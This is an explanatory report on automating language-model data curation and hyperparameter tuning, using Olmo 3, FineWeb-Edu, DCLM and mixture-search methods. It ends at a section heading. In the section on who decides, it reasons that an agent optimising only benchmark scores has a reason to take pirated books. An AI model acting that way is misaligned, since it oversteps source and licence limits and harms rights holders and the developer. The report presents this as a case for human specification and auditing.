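# Can Language Models Take Over Data Curation and Hyperparameter Tuning?

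## The steps of training a language model, and who carries them out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers behind those probabilities. A training program feeds in existing text, checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and nudges the parameters so that this probability rises. The quantity that the program pushes down is the training loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

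$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of one.

Training software nudges the network's weights automatically, but somebody has to curate the data and choose the hyperparameters. Data curation means choosing, cleaning, removing, rewriting and mixing the training documents. Hyperparameters are settings chosen outside the training loop, such as the learning rate (how large each nudge is), the batch size (how much text the network processes between nudges) and the number of layers. Researchers and engineers have made most of these decisions themselves and used conventional software to carry them out. Language models can now read documents, write code and start experiments, so some research groups have begun to give them parts of the job. How much they can take over differs from one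 part to the next.

Most companies keep their training recipes private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes its own in full, and its Olmo 3 models are the worked example here. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3*, and released the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

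### From raw web pages to a training set

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It added code from GitHub, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, and 238 million PDF files that its own crawler gathered, mainly from academic sites.

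A web page's HTML mixes the article with menus, advertisements and formatting code. An extraction program keeps the readable text and discards the rest. After extraction, the team used simple rules for a first round of filtering, dropping pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

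Duplicate removal took three passes. The first compared hashes, short codes computed from each text, and deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents. The second used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap, to remove near-copies such as the same article under two different page headers. This left 9.8 billion documents. The third searched documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that also occurred elsewhere, and removed 14 percent of the remaining text. Repeated text makes training less efficient, and the benefit of repeating a document fades after a handful of copies.

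The remaining text still varied greatly in quality, so the team trained a classifier, a small program that learns from examples of wanted and unwanted text and scores every document. The team used mostly chat conversations and written explanations as the wanted examples, and ordinary web text as the unwanted ones. A similar program sorted documents by topic. The 24 topics and 20 quality levels divided the web text into 480 bins, and the team could choose how much to use from each.

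The data mixture is how much of the training data comes from each source or subject. Nobody can work out the best mixture by reading documents, and trying mixtures on the full-size model would take far too much compute, so teams use proxy runs, which are small training runs that predict what a choice will do in a large one. The Olmo procedure trained about five times as many models as there were sources, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mixture. It scored each model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A regression on those scores estimated how each source's share affected each benchmark, and a search program looked for the mixture with the best predicted average, under a limit on how often any source could repeat. In a check with models of 1 billion parameters, the optimised web mixture beat the natural one on average, though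 scores on 13 of 54 tasks were slightly worse.

### Settings, the main run and post-training

Teams also use proxy runs to choose hyperparameters and architecture. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes the usual method. A team starts from a design that already works, changes one thing per run, and adopts only changes it has tested. For SmolLM3, the standard test was to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of text, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips). In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but needs to test a helpful change for longer before relying on it at full size. The company ran more than 100 such tests. These tests and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

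The Olmo team did less of this for its base model. It kept most settings from the previous generation, worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger model.

During the main run, people mostly wait, watch the loss for spikes, and test checkpoints on benchmarks. Olmo 3's larger model trained for about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. A checkpoint's score depends heavily on the learning rate at that point in training, so the Olmo 3 team averaged the parameters of four checkpoints, taken 1,000 steps apart, and tested the average.

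Pretraining ended with a shorter phase, which the team calls midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning. Much of this data came from rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites existing documents in new words or formats. To test a candidate dataset, the team typically continued training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team examined 25 sources in 80 such tests and kept five. A final phase of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can handle at once.

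Post-training comes after that and uses smaller, more selective data to make the model follow instructions and solve tasks. Olmo 3 went through three stages of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The team did have to search for settings in post-training. It tried four learning rates for the fine-tuning stage alone because, as Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge, theory offers less guidance there than in pretraining. The whole sequence for the larger model took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the research that preceded it.

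Evaluation is formally the last step, but every earlier choice depends on it. Training loss alone is not a sufficient measure. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, so the model with the lower loss is not necessarily more capable. Benchmarks are also limited, because small models score no better than chance on many of them. For its proxy runs, the Olmo team therefore measured bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This number changes well before a small model starts getting answers right.

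### What the Olmo 3 team decided by hand

Programs did nearly all the document handling in this project, and some also computed choices, but people still made many of the decisions.

| Step | What people decided |
|---|---|
| Collecting | Drew up lists of valuable websites for a late crawl; saved small sources, and text in question-and-answer form, for the end of pretraining |
| Filtering | Took over an earlier project's rules with small changes; picked the examples from which the quality classifier learned |
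| Personal data | Had annotators work out which types of PDF were never meant for the public, and which personal details matter |
| Mixing | Found the topic mixture on another project's web data, because their own was not ready, and expected it to carry over; fixed code at 25 percent while searching for the best blend of programming languages |
| Hyperparameters | Kept most of the old settings; stretched the smaller model's learning-rate schedule and cut the larger one's short |
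| Midtraining | Chose the balance between mathematics and code on one side and general knowledge on the other; rebuilt datasets whose licences were too restrictive |
| Evaluation | Set the threshold for an automatic grouping of benchmarks, then moved a few by hand; threw out noisy ones; set four aside as held-out benchmarks, which nobody consulted before release |
| Leaked test questions | Tuned the detector by reading what it caught; reworked it after it mishandled two benchmarks |

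In several of these entries, the team overruled or limited a computed result. For instance, they had an optimised topic mixture for web text but dropped it in midtraining because it brought no gain there and complicated the work.

Other decisions have no correct answer that can be found by measurement. In one experiment, a midtraining mixture heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher than the final mixture on mathematics benchmarks (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on open-ended general questions (65.9 against 73.1). Which mixture is better depends on what the model is for.

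The team also investigated an unexpected result. When they included the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. This was mostly because the model had begun to print the markers in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read, and not because it had forgotten its arithmetic. A person or agent who looked only at the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the data.

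### Three kinds of automation

"Automated" can mean quite different things in a project like this, and the rest of the discussion depends on keeping them apart.

A *fixed program* applies rules that people wrote, the same way every time, with no language model involved. Olmo 3's duplicate remover is a fixed program. Its quality classifier is also one, even though it learned from examples, because people chose the examples and decided how to use the scores. The search for the best mixture counts too, because people set the options, the goal and the limits, even though the search produces a decision.

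A *model component* is a language model that performs one operation inside a procedure people designed. The clearest case is a quality scorer, such as the one the ZGCM Team (2026) used in *ZGCM-1* for its own open model with 7 billion parameters. A judge model (a language model that scores text in place of a person) graded post-training examples for educational value, sound logic, factual consistency and a few other qualities. Fixed rules then sorted the examples into tiers based on these grades. Discarding about half of the examples raised the average score over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83, although scores fell on some of them. This small gain suggests that the grades and rules together carried useful information.

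A *designing agent* decides which scorer to build, builds it, looks at the results and changes the plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold (the paper calls it a "harness"), which is the surrounding code that supplies instructions and tools and keeps this loop running. In data work, a designing agent produces a curation policy, which is an explicit, executable rule that turns a pool of raw data into a training set.

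The ZGCM Team partly achieved this. For each data source, its agents repeated a loop in which scripts filtered the documents, a strong model audited the output, and the script was revised in response to the failures found. People designed the loop and made spot checks. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) went further, but with model architecture rather than data. A single agent proposed the hypotheses, changed the code, ran the experiments and chose which results to keep, over hundreds of chip-hours. People wrote the opening brief, declared when one phase ended and the next began, and stepped in when the agent got stuck or went wrong.

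A model is a designing agent, rather than a component, if it may change the procedure. Designing agents vary in how much they decide. *AgentX* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, separates agents that search for better solutions to a given task from agents that also formulate the research problem. The ZGCM rubric has five levels. At the second, AI runs a cleaning pipeline that people defined. At the third, it proposes changes and asks for approval. At the fourth, it works out its own quality criteria and checks them against the results of training. Nine of the project's main contributors rated their own experience on this scale. For data cleaning, four chose the second level and five chose the third. For running and monitoring experiments, eight chose the fourth or fifth. These ratings are impressions, but the contributors had used the same agents for both jobs.

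### Why a good scorer is not yet a good designer

A model's success as a component, such as a grader of documents, is weak evidence that it can design a filter. A model that grades documents well presumably has some grasp of what makes text useful, which should help it design one. But the Olmo 3 filter for personal data shows one reason the evidence is weak.

In that filter, a language model from Google read the first page of each PDF and reported whether it contained sensitive information about a person, and a smaller model reported what type of document it was. A model can answer both of these narrow questions well, but people did the design work. They discovered, after several attempts, that the filter would not work with the first question alone. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement has to be removed. Even a model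 that answered the first question perfectly would have removed the conference papers too.

The feedback differs as well. Anyone can check a document's grade by reading the document, but testing a filter requires training a model on the text it keeps. That takes time and money, and the result is mixed with seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Intuition is a poor substitute for this test. Hugging Face cites evidence that scientific papers from the archive arXiv can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training text. A high score for those papers would be accurate, but the highest-scoring text isn't necessarily what a small model should train on.

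When a language model serves as a component, people build checks around it to catch its mistakes. An agent that does the design work writes many of the checks itself, so it may miss its own mistakes. The ZGCM Team had this problem when it built a diagnostic benchmark with the help of language models. The models drafted questions, reference answers and scoring code, and researchers used much of what they produced. Leaving the models to revise the benchmark on their own did not work well enough, because they could repeat their earlier assumptions or miss errors that had a common cause.

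An agent that plans experiments can also fail in ways that a model that only scores documents can't, and accurate scoring would not reveal those failures. The long-running architecture agent was biased in its choice of what to try next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* traces most of the bias to the workflow's rule for evaluating results, and the rest to risk aversion after bold attempts had failed and to anchoring on papers the agent already knew.

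So a scorer and a designing agent need different trials. For a scorer, it is enough to replace the human reader with the scorer, keep the rest of the procedure the same, and see whether the results hold up. A designing agent needs a trial of the whole procedure. One model is trained on data from the agent's procedure, and another on data from a human team's procedure with the same total cost. Both models are then tested on benchmarks that neither the agent nor the team had seen.

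## Collecting the raw text

Developers get their training text from seven main kinds of source. The largest is the web. Developers either use Common Crawl, the public web archive that Olmo 3 started from, or run their own crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and save them. Language models can already do much of the technical work for each source. The work left for people and organisations mostly concerns permission, money and legal risk.

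| Source | What models can do now | What people or organisations do |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Write extraction rules, or mark the main text on each page | Accept the copyright risk in the pages |
| A developer's own crawler | Write and repair the crawler; suggest sites | Decide whether to respect refusals and whether to pay |
| Licensed archives | Find candidates; draft and compare contracts | Negotiate and sign |
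| Scanned books and PDFs | Transcribe page images | Obtain the books lawfully; decide which private documents to leave out |
| Code | Read licence files and sort projects by them | Decide which licences are acceptable |
| Paid experts | Draft the tasks; check what comes back | Recruit, pay and settle disputes |
| Model-generated text | Write it | Check whether the model's owner allows training on its output |

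Common Crawl requires the least negotiation. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a new web corpus, notes that the archive is free for any purpose, including commercial use. But the archive's terms can't grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the pages. Ready-made datasets have the same problem. An agent can find and download them from a hub such as Hugging Face's, but it then relies on whoever assembled them to have had permission.

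### Extracting text from web pages

Extraction programs such as Trafilatura usually use a long list of hand-written rules to find the article on a web page. The same rules have to work on every site, so the programs often keep menus and other clutter. An engineer could write better rules for one site, but couldn't do so separately for millions of sites.

*AutoClean* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to create rules for extracting and cleaning a website's text. The software first divides the site into sections whose pages share the same HTML layout. One agent looks at a few pages from a section and marks the pieces of text worth keeping. Ordinary code turns these marks into paths (addresses within the page's HTML) and sorts them into those to keep and those to delete. An agent then describes the remaining faults, and another picks suitable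 cleaning tools from a library, for example one that deletes very short lines. An inspector agent judges the result on fresh pages. If too much of the text is poor, the process starts again, and after three failures the system abandons the section. Rules that pass can run on every page in the section without a language model, so the cost, about $40 per website, doesn't grow with the number of pages.

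The trial used a terabyte of Common Crawl pages from 20 websites, which the software split into 723 sections. The rules for 500 sections passed on the first attempt, and those for another 61 passed after one or two retries. The agents failed on the other 162, or 22 percent.

Four professional annotators compared AutoClean with Trafilatura on 300 pages. AutoClean left navigation text on 6 percent of them and Trafilatura on 30 percent. For other irrelevant text, the figures were 3 and 18 percent. The comparison probably favors AutoClean, because the pages came from sections that had already passed its own inspection. The published counts also cover only leftover clutter, not how much good text either method deleted.

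AutoClean's agents could only mark text and choose from existing tools. Current models can write and debug a whole extraction script, much as the ZGCM Team's agents did with their cleaning scripts. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the 22 percent failure rate is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

Another approach is to have a model read every page. *AICC* (2025) describes a small model with 0.6 billion parameters that labels each part of a page as main text or not, and keeps formulas, code and tables intact. On 7,887 pages marked up by annotators, it scored 0.82 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 would be a perfect match. The project used it to build a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens. *CORTEX* (2026) still relied on Trafilatura and a similar rule-based program, probably because such programs need much less computing power to process billions of pages.

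### Scanned documents and paid experts

Older recognition software reads a scanned page character by character and tends to jumble columns, tables and formulas. olmOCR, a language model the Allen Institute released in 2025 and used on Olmo 3's PDFs, takes an image of the page and writes out the text in reading order. To train its successor, olmOCR 2, the institute rewarded the model for passing automatic tests, such as whether a given sentence appears in the output or whether two passages are in the right order. These tests matter because a language model's mistakes are harder to notice than the older software's. It can fill an illegible patch with fluent text that was never on the page, and a reader who sees only the transcript has no reason to suspect it.

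Developers also pay people to write what the web lacks, such as worked solutions to hard problems or rules for grading answers. Models can draft the tasks and check submissions for mistakes, but developers still have to find qualified people and agree on pay. How much human-written material developers need depends on what their models can't yet do. Once a model reliably solves a type of chemistry problem, developers have little reason to pay chemists to write solutions, though they may still want chemists to check the model's answers.

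### Books and the courts

A model can transcribe a book quickly, but the developer's legal position depends partly on how it got the book. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took millions of books from pirate websites. In 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that acquiring them from pirate websites was wrongful. Authors and publishers then settled with the company for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and rightsholders have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026).

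Alsup's view of training doesn't bind courts elsewhere. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, but it's still unclear how far this exception covers training. The first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. On 3 November, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In case the court does take them up, he argued that training involves copying but that applying the exception would not unreasonably harm rightholders. His advice isn't binding. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* lists two more pending cases. The rules may also change. The Brussels Times' *EU probes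 copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission was asking for views on copyright and AI.

### Websites that refuse or charge

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. For a long time most owners were happy to admit crawlers, because search engines sent visitors in return. AI companies send far fewer. In *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代*, Tsuchimoto (2026) reports 1,100 crawler visits per referred visitor for OpenAI and 42,000 for Anthropic.

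Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than 20 percent of web domains, can enforce a site owner's refusal by stopping a crawler before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it began letting owners choose whether to admit AI crawlers. A year later, Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced separate controls for search, for training and for agents that fetch a page on a user's behalf. These controls are hard to apply to a crawler that collects pages for both search and training, as Google's does. Cloudflare planned to block such crawlers from 15 September 2026 on any site that had refused training, which would have cut the site off from search as well.

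Cloudflare changed the plan before that date. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting that blocks crawlers used only for training, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but admits the combined crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft with an instruction not to train on the pages. Owners can still block the combined crawlers, but they lose the search traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, points out that under the new setting those three companies still receive the pages and decide whether to honour the owner's preference. Microsoft aims to support the new rule in early 2027. The companies' compliance matters because about 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and combined crawlers are common. A chart in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* attributes 51.8 percent of crawling to training alone and 36.6 percent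 to mixed purposes.

Some owners would rather sell access. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a system in which the owner sets a price and the crawler accepts it in its request header. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) added in June that the site's software can vary the price by request. Programs on both sides can therefore complete a sale without anybody reading a contract. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Cloudflare is now moving to payment by use, because a company can crawl an article once and use it many times. Payment by use should work better for chatbots that look up pages than for training, where it is hard to count how often a model draws on one article.

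### Disclosure and removal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which sets a common minimum for these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as six pages long. Developers use it to give details of the model, the sources of its data (including crawled pages, user data and synthetic text), and what they did about copyright restrictions and illegal content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

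An agent with access to the training records could probably fill in most of this form in an afternoon. Yet Blankvoort and colleagues found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that many developers had so far published thin summaries or none.

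Companies that train large models can complete a six-page form, so the delay must have another cause, perhaps secrecy or fear of lawsuits. At least one developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models, is openly fighting a similar California law. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI took its case to an appeals court on 18 November.

The Commission won't audit the training content itself, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete summary leaves out the practices and reasons behind a dataset. If an agent chose the sources, the developer may not know those reasons either, unless it kept the agent's records.

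People can also ask a developer to remove their personal data. A model can search a corpus for a name and work out which person with that name a page is about. The developer has to confirm who is asking, decide whether the law obliges it to comply, and answer to a regulator if it gets this wrong. Deleting the documents affects only future training, because existing models have already learned from them.

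### Would a more capable model change who decides?

Permission and liability limit a language model's authority to collect text, however capable it is. Downloading pirated books takes little skill, and Anthropic paid a settlement because it chose to do so. A licence requires the owner's agreement, which a more capable buyer can't supply. The developer is also liable when something goes wrong, so it has good reason to leave these decisions to people who are accountable for them.

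But an agent's authority partly depends on its ability, because people delegate more to an agent they trust. A company could already give an agent a budget for buying pages through Pay Per Crawl and have a person approve anything above a certain price. With a more reliable agent, the company might raise that limit or let the agent accept standard licences. People would then make fewer decisions, mostly about what limits to set, but the company would still be liable for every purchase.

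Better models can also remove the need for some decisions. A developer whose model writes good training text may not need to license another archive, and developers need fewer expert-written solutions as models learn to write them. AutoClean's 162 failures also came from limits in the model's ability, and a newer model would probably do better.

Legal uncertainty is harder to classify. A model might predict a court's ruling better than the company's lawyers, but until the court rules, somebody has to decide how much risk to take. That decision depends on both the odds and how large a loss the company could withstand.

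Delegating the collection of raw text is risky because an agent that designs a data procedure judges its choices by benchmark scores, which don't measure whether the developer has permission to use the text. Pirated textbooks may well raise those scores, so an agent told only to improve the model has a reason to use such books, and no training run would reveal the problem. The developer therefore has to specify in advance which sources and licences are acceptable, and then check the agent's record of where each document came from.

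## Filtering and mixing documents

After collecting text, a developer has to decide which documents to train on and how much to take from each source. Fixed rules remove spam and broken pages, but they can't distinguish a clear explanation of photosynthesis from well-punctuated celebrity gossip. A language model can, so many developers now use one to judge quality, usually by training a small classifier to imitate its judgments.

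The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People write a rubric, and a large language model uses it to score a sample of documents.
2. A small classifier learns to predict those scores.
3. The classifier scores the whole corpus.
4. People try several cut-offs in proxy runs and pick one.

### FineWeb-Edu

Hugging Face made this procedure popular in 2024 with a corpus called FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The team started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text already filtered by rules and stripped of duplicates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 of the pages for educational value, from 0 to 5.

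*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints a version of the rubric, in which a page accumulates up to five points. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and another for covering the topic, even if the coverage is superficial or disorganised. It earns a third if it suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. Only an outstanding page for teaching schoolchildren gets all five. The team aimed the rubric at school level because it didn't want the model to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

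The team trained the classifier on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested it on the other 50,000. At a cut-off of 3, its F1 score was 82 percent. (F1 is high only if the classifier accepts most of the pages that Llama would have accepted and few others.) This score measures only agreement with Llama, so the team also needed training runs.

In those runs, a cut-off of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short description. It left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the corpus. The team then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Guessing alone scores 25 percent on MMLU, so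 filtering raised the margin over guessing from 8 to 12 points.

Developers still use the procedure with few changes. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that kept the original prompt and sample but replaced Llama with an open-source model because of Llama's restrictions. Its classifier then scored 24.5 billion documents. For a German corpus, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) added rubrics for coherence and information value and trained a separate classifier for each. Developers may also need to check which model can apply the rubric in a given language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its model and prompt using 50 Romanian web pages scored by hand and 50 translated pages that already had scores.

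### DCLM and later corpora

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents DCLM, a contest in data selection. Participants pick documents from the same pool and train with the same code and settings, so differences in the final scores come from the data.

For their own entry, they used no rubric and instead trained fastText, a fast program that classifies text by its words and short word sequences, on about 400,000 examples. Half were random web pages. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the tenth of the pool that most resembled this second half.

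A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 without a quality filter and 30.2 with the fastText filter, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Filtering by asking a language model whether each document would be helpful gave only 28.6. A 2026 model might filter better, but it would still take far more compute than fastText.

The choice of examples also mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the wanted examples instead, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.0 to 35.7. As with arXiv papers, text that looks ideal was a poor guide to what helps a model learn. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

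A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 percent on MMLU when trained on 280 billion tokens from DCLM's corpus, and 37.3 percent when trained on the same number from FineWeb-Edu. The choice of classifier may not explain the whole gap, because the two projects also extracted text and removed duplicates differently.

Later corpora mostly combine the two approaches. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses several classifiers to score each document. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) cites a comparison in which the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC gave the best average results among established open English corpora. Some developers reuse existing filters. About 80 percent of the training mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026) is web text, mostly from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the team did little further filtering.

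The best corpus can also differ by language. *Jais 2* (2026) compared three English web corpora for a bilingual model at four small sizes. One gave the best English results and another the best Arabic results. The team chose the one that was best for Arabic because Arabic was its priority.

### Why a small classifier does the scoring

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Training needs about six, because the software also has to work out how to change each parameter. If a scorer with $N_s$ parameters reads the same $D$ tokens on which a model with $N_t$ parameters trains, then

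$$\frac{\text{cost of scoring}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{2N_sD}{6N_tD} = \frac{N_s}{3N_t}.$$

| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Score those tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Score them with a 0.1-billion-parameter classifier | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Score 460,000 pages of 600 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

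Scoring every document with the large model would take nearly a quarter as much compute as the training run. The small classifier needs 700 times less compute than the large model, and labelling the sample adds almost none.

The actual ratio is worse for the large model, because the scorer also has to process the documents that the filter discards. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 100-billion-parameter model once on the 1.3 trillion tokens the filter kept would take 7.8 × 10²³, so filtering would take more than twice as much computation as training.

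Published costs show a similar gap. Running FineWeb-Edu's classifier on the whole corpus took 6,000 chip-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 per hour. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. fastText is cheaper still, and according to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), it can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors.

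Developers could feasibly use a scorer between these extremes. One with 1 billion parameters would add about 4 percent to the compute needed for the 100-billion-parameter run on FineWeb-Edu, though it might not choose better text.

### Setting the mixture automatically

Most automatic methods for setting the mixture resemble the one behind Olmo 3, which trains a proxy model on each of many random mixtures and fits a regression to the results. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes the same steps in the earlier method RegMix (2024). The original RegMix study used 512 small models for 17 sources.

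Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the choices behind Olmo 3's procedure. They checked whether tiny models rank mixtures in the same order as a 1-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for models with 30 million. They also found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ sources. For 24 topics, that is 75 runs, which together take less than a tenth of the computing needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

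The method then fits a curve for each benchmark $i$,

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i^\top p),$$

where $p$ lists the share of each source, and $c_i$ and $A_i$ are numbers estimated from the proxy runs. The curve predicts bits per byte, so lower is better. Finally, a program solves

$$\min_p\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i(p) + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_j \le \frac{kN_j}{R}.$$

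The first term is the average prediction over $n$ benchmarks, and the second penalizes moving away from $p_0$, the mixture in which the sources naturally occur. The penalty helps because the predictions contain errors. In real training, the mixture with the best predicted score did not give the best result, and a modest penalty improved it. The condition on the right limits how many times the run may repeat a source to $k$, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens available from source $j$ and $R$ is the length of the run in tokens. Without this limit, the chosen mixture could be 40 percent code when code makes up only 5 percent of the available text, and the run would repeat the code eight times.

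Sources also change during a project, as people add, split or repair datasets. Chen and colleagues kept the relative proportions of the sources that hadn't changed. Over five such updates, this took 74 percent fewer proxy runs than starting again each time and kept 95 percent of the benefit. The final mixture improved results by 11.6 percent over the natural one.

Researchers disagree about how small the proxy runs can be. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) says that tiny runs become inaccurate for mathematics and code, which small models barely learn. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that uses much more compute, training about 60 models of 0.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. *FastMix* (2026) reports cutting the search from hundreds of chip-hours to about one.

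*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a loop that searches for a data mixture without training models for most of the search. Meta used it to build a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones from a pool of 194 sources. A program groups sample documents into 64 clusters and scores each document by how many short word sequences it shares with a target cluster. It then accepts documents at random, with better odds for higher scores, and each source's share of the accepted documents becomes its share of the mixture. The program repeats this up to five times, which takes about 2,000 processor-hours in total.

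The team then trains a small model on 50 billion tokens of the proposed mixture. It uses the model's scores on 20 benchmarks to adjust the sources, filter thresholds and proportions for the next round, and stops when scores no longer rise. If a skill stays weak, the team adds model-written text aimed at it. The team did not train its own quality classifier, but it kept the filters that came with its sources. The final mixture was 59 percent general web text, nearly all of it from Olmo 3's corpus.

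The finished model solved 30.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the next best small model in the comparison solved 15.6 percent. Its post-training also contributed to this result. It scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, below several models of similar size.

None of these methods needs a language model to choose the mixture. People still supply the sources, divide them into topics, set the limit on repetition and often provide a starting mixture, as the Laguna team did by hand. Above all, they choose the benchmarks and how much each one counts. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and common-sense questions. As they loosened the limit on repetition, the share of software text rose and the share of literature fell, which is unsurprising because none of the tasks tested literary skill.

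Even sensible benchmarks can be weighted badly. Zhao and colleagues gave six categories of benchmark equal weight when ranking mixtures. They later found that code scores were by far the best predictor of the tool-using ability they wanted, but left reweighting for future work.

### What filters throw away

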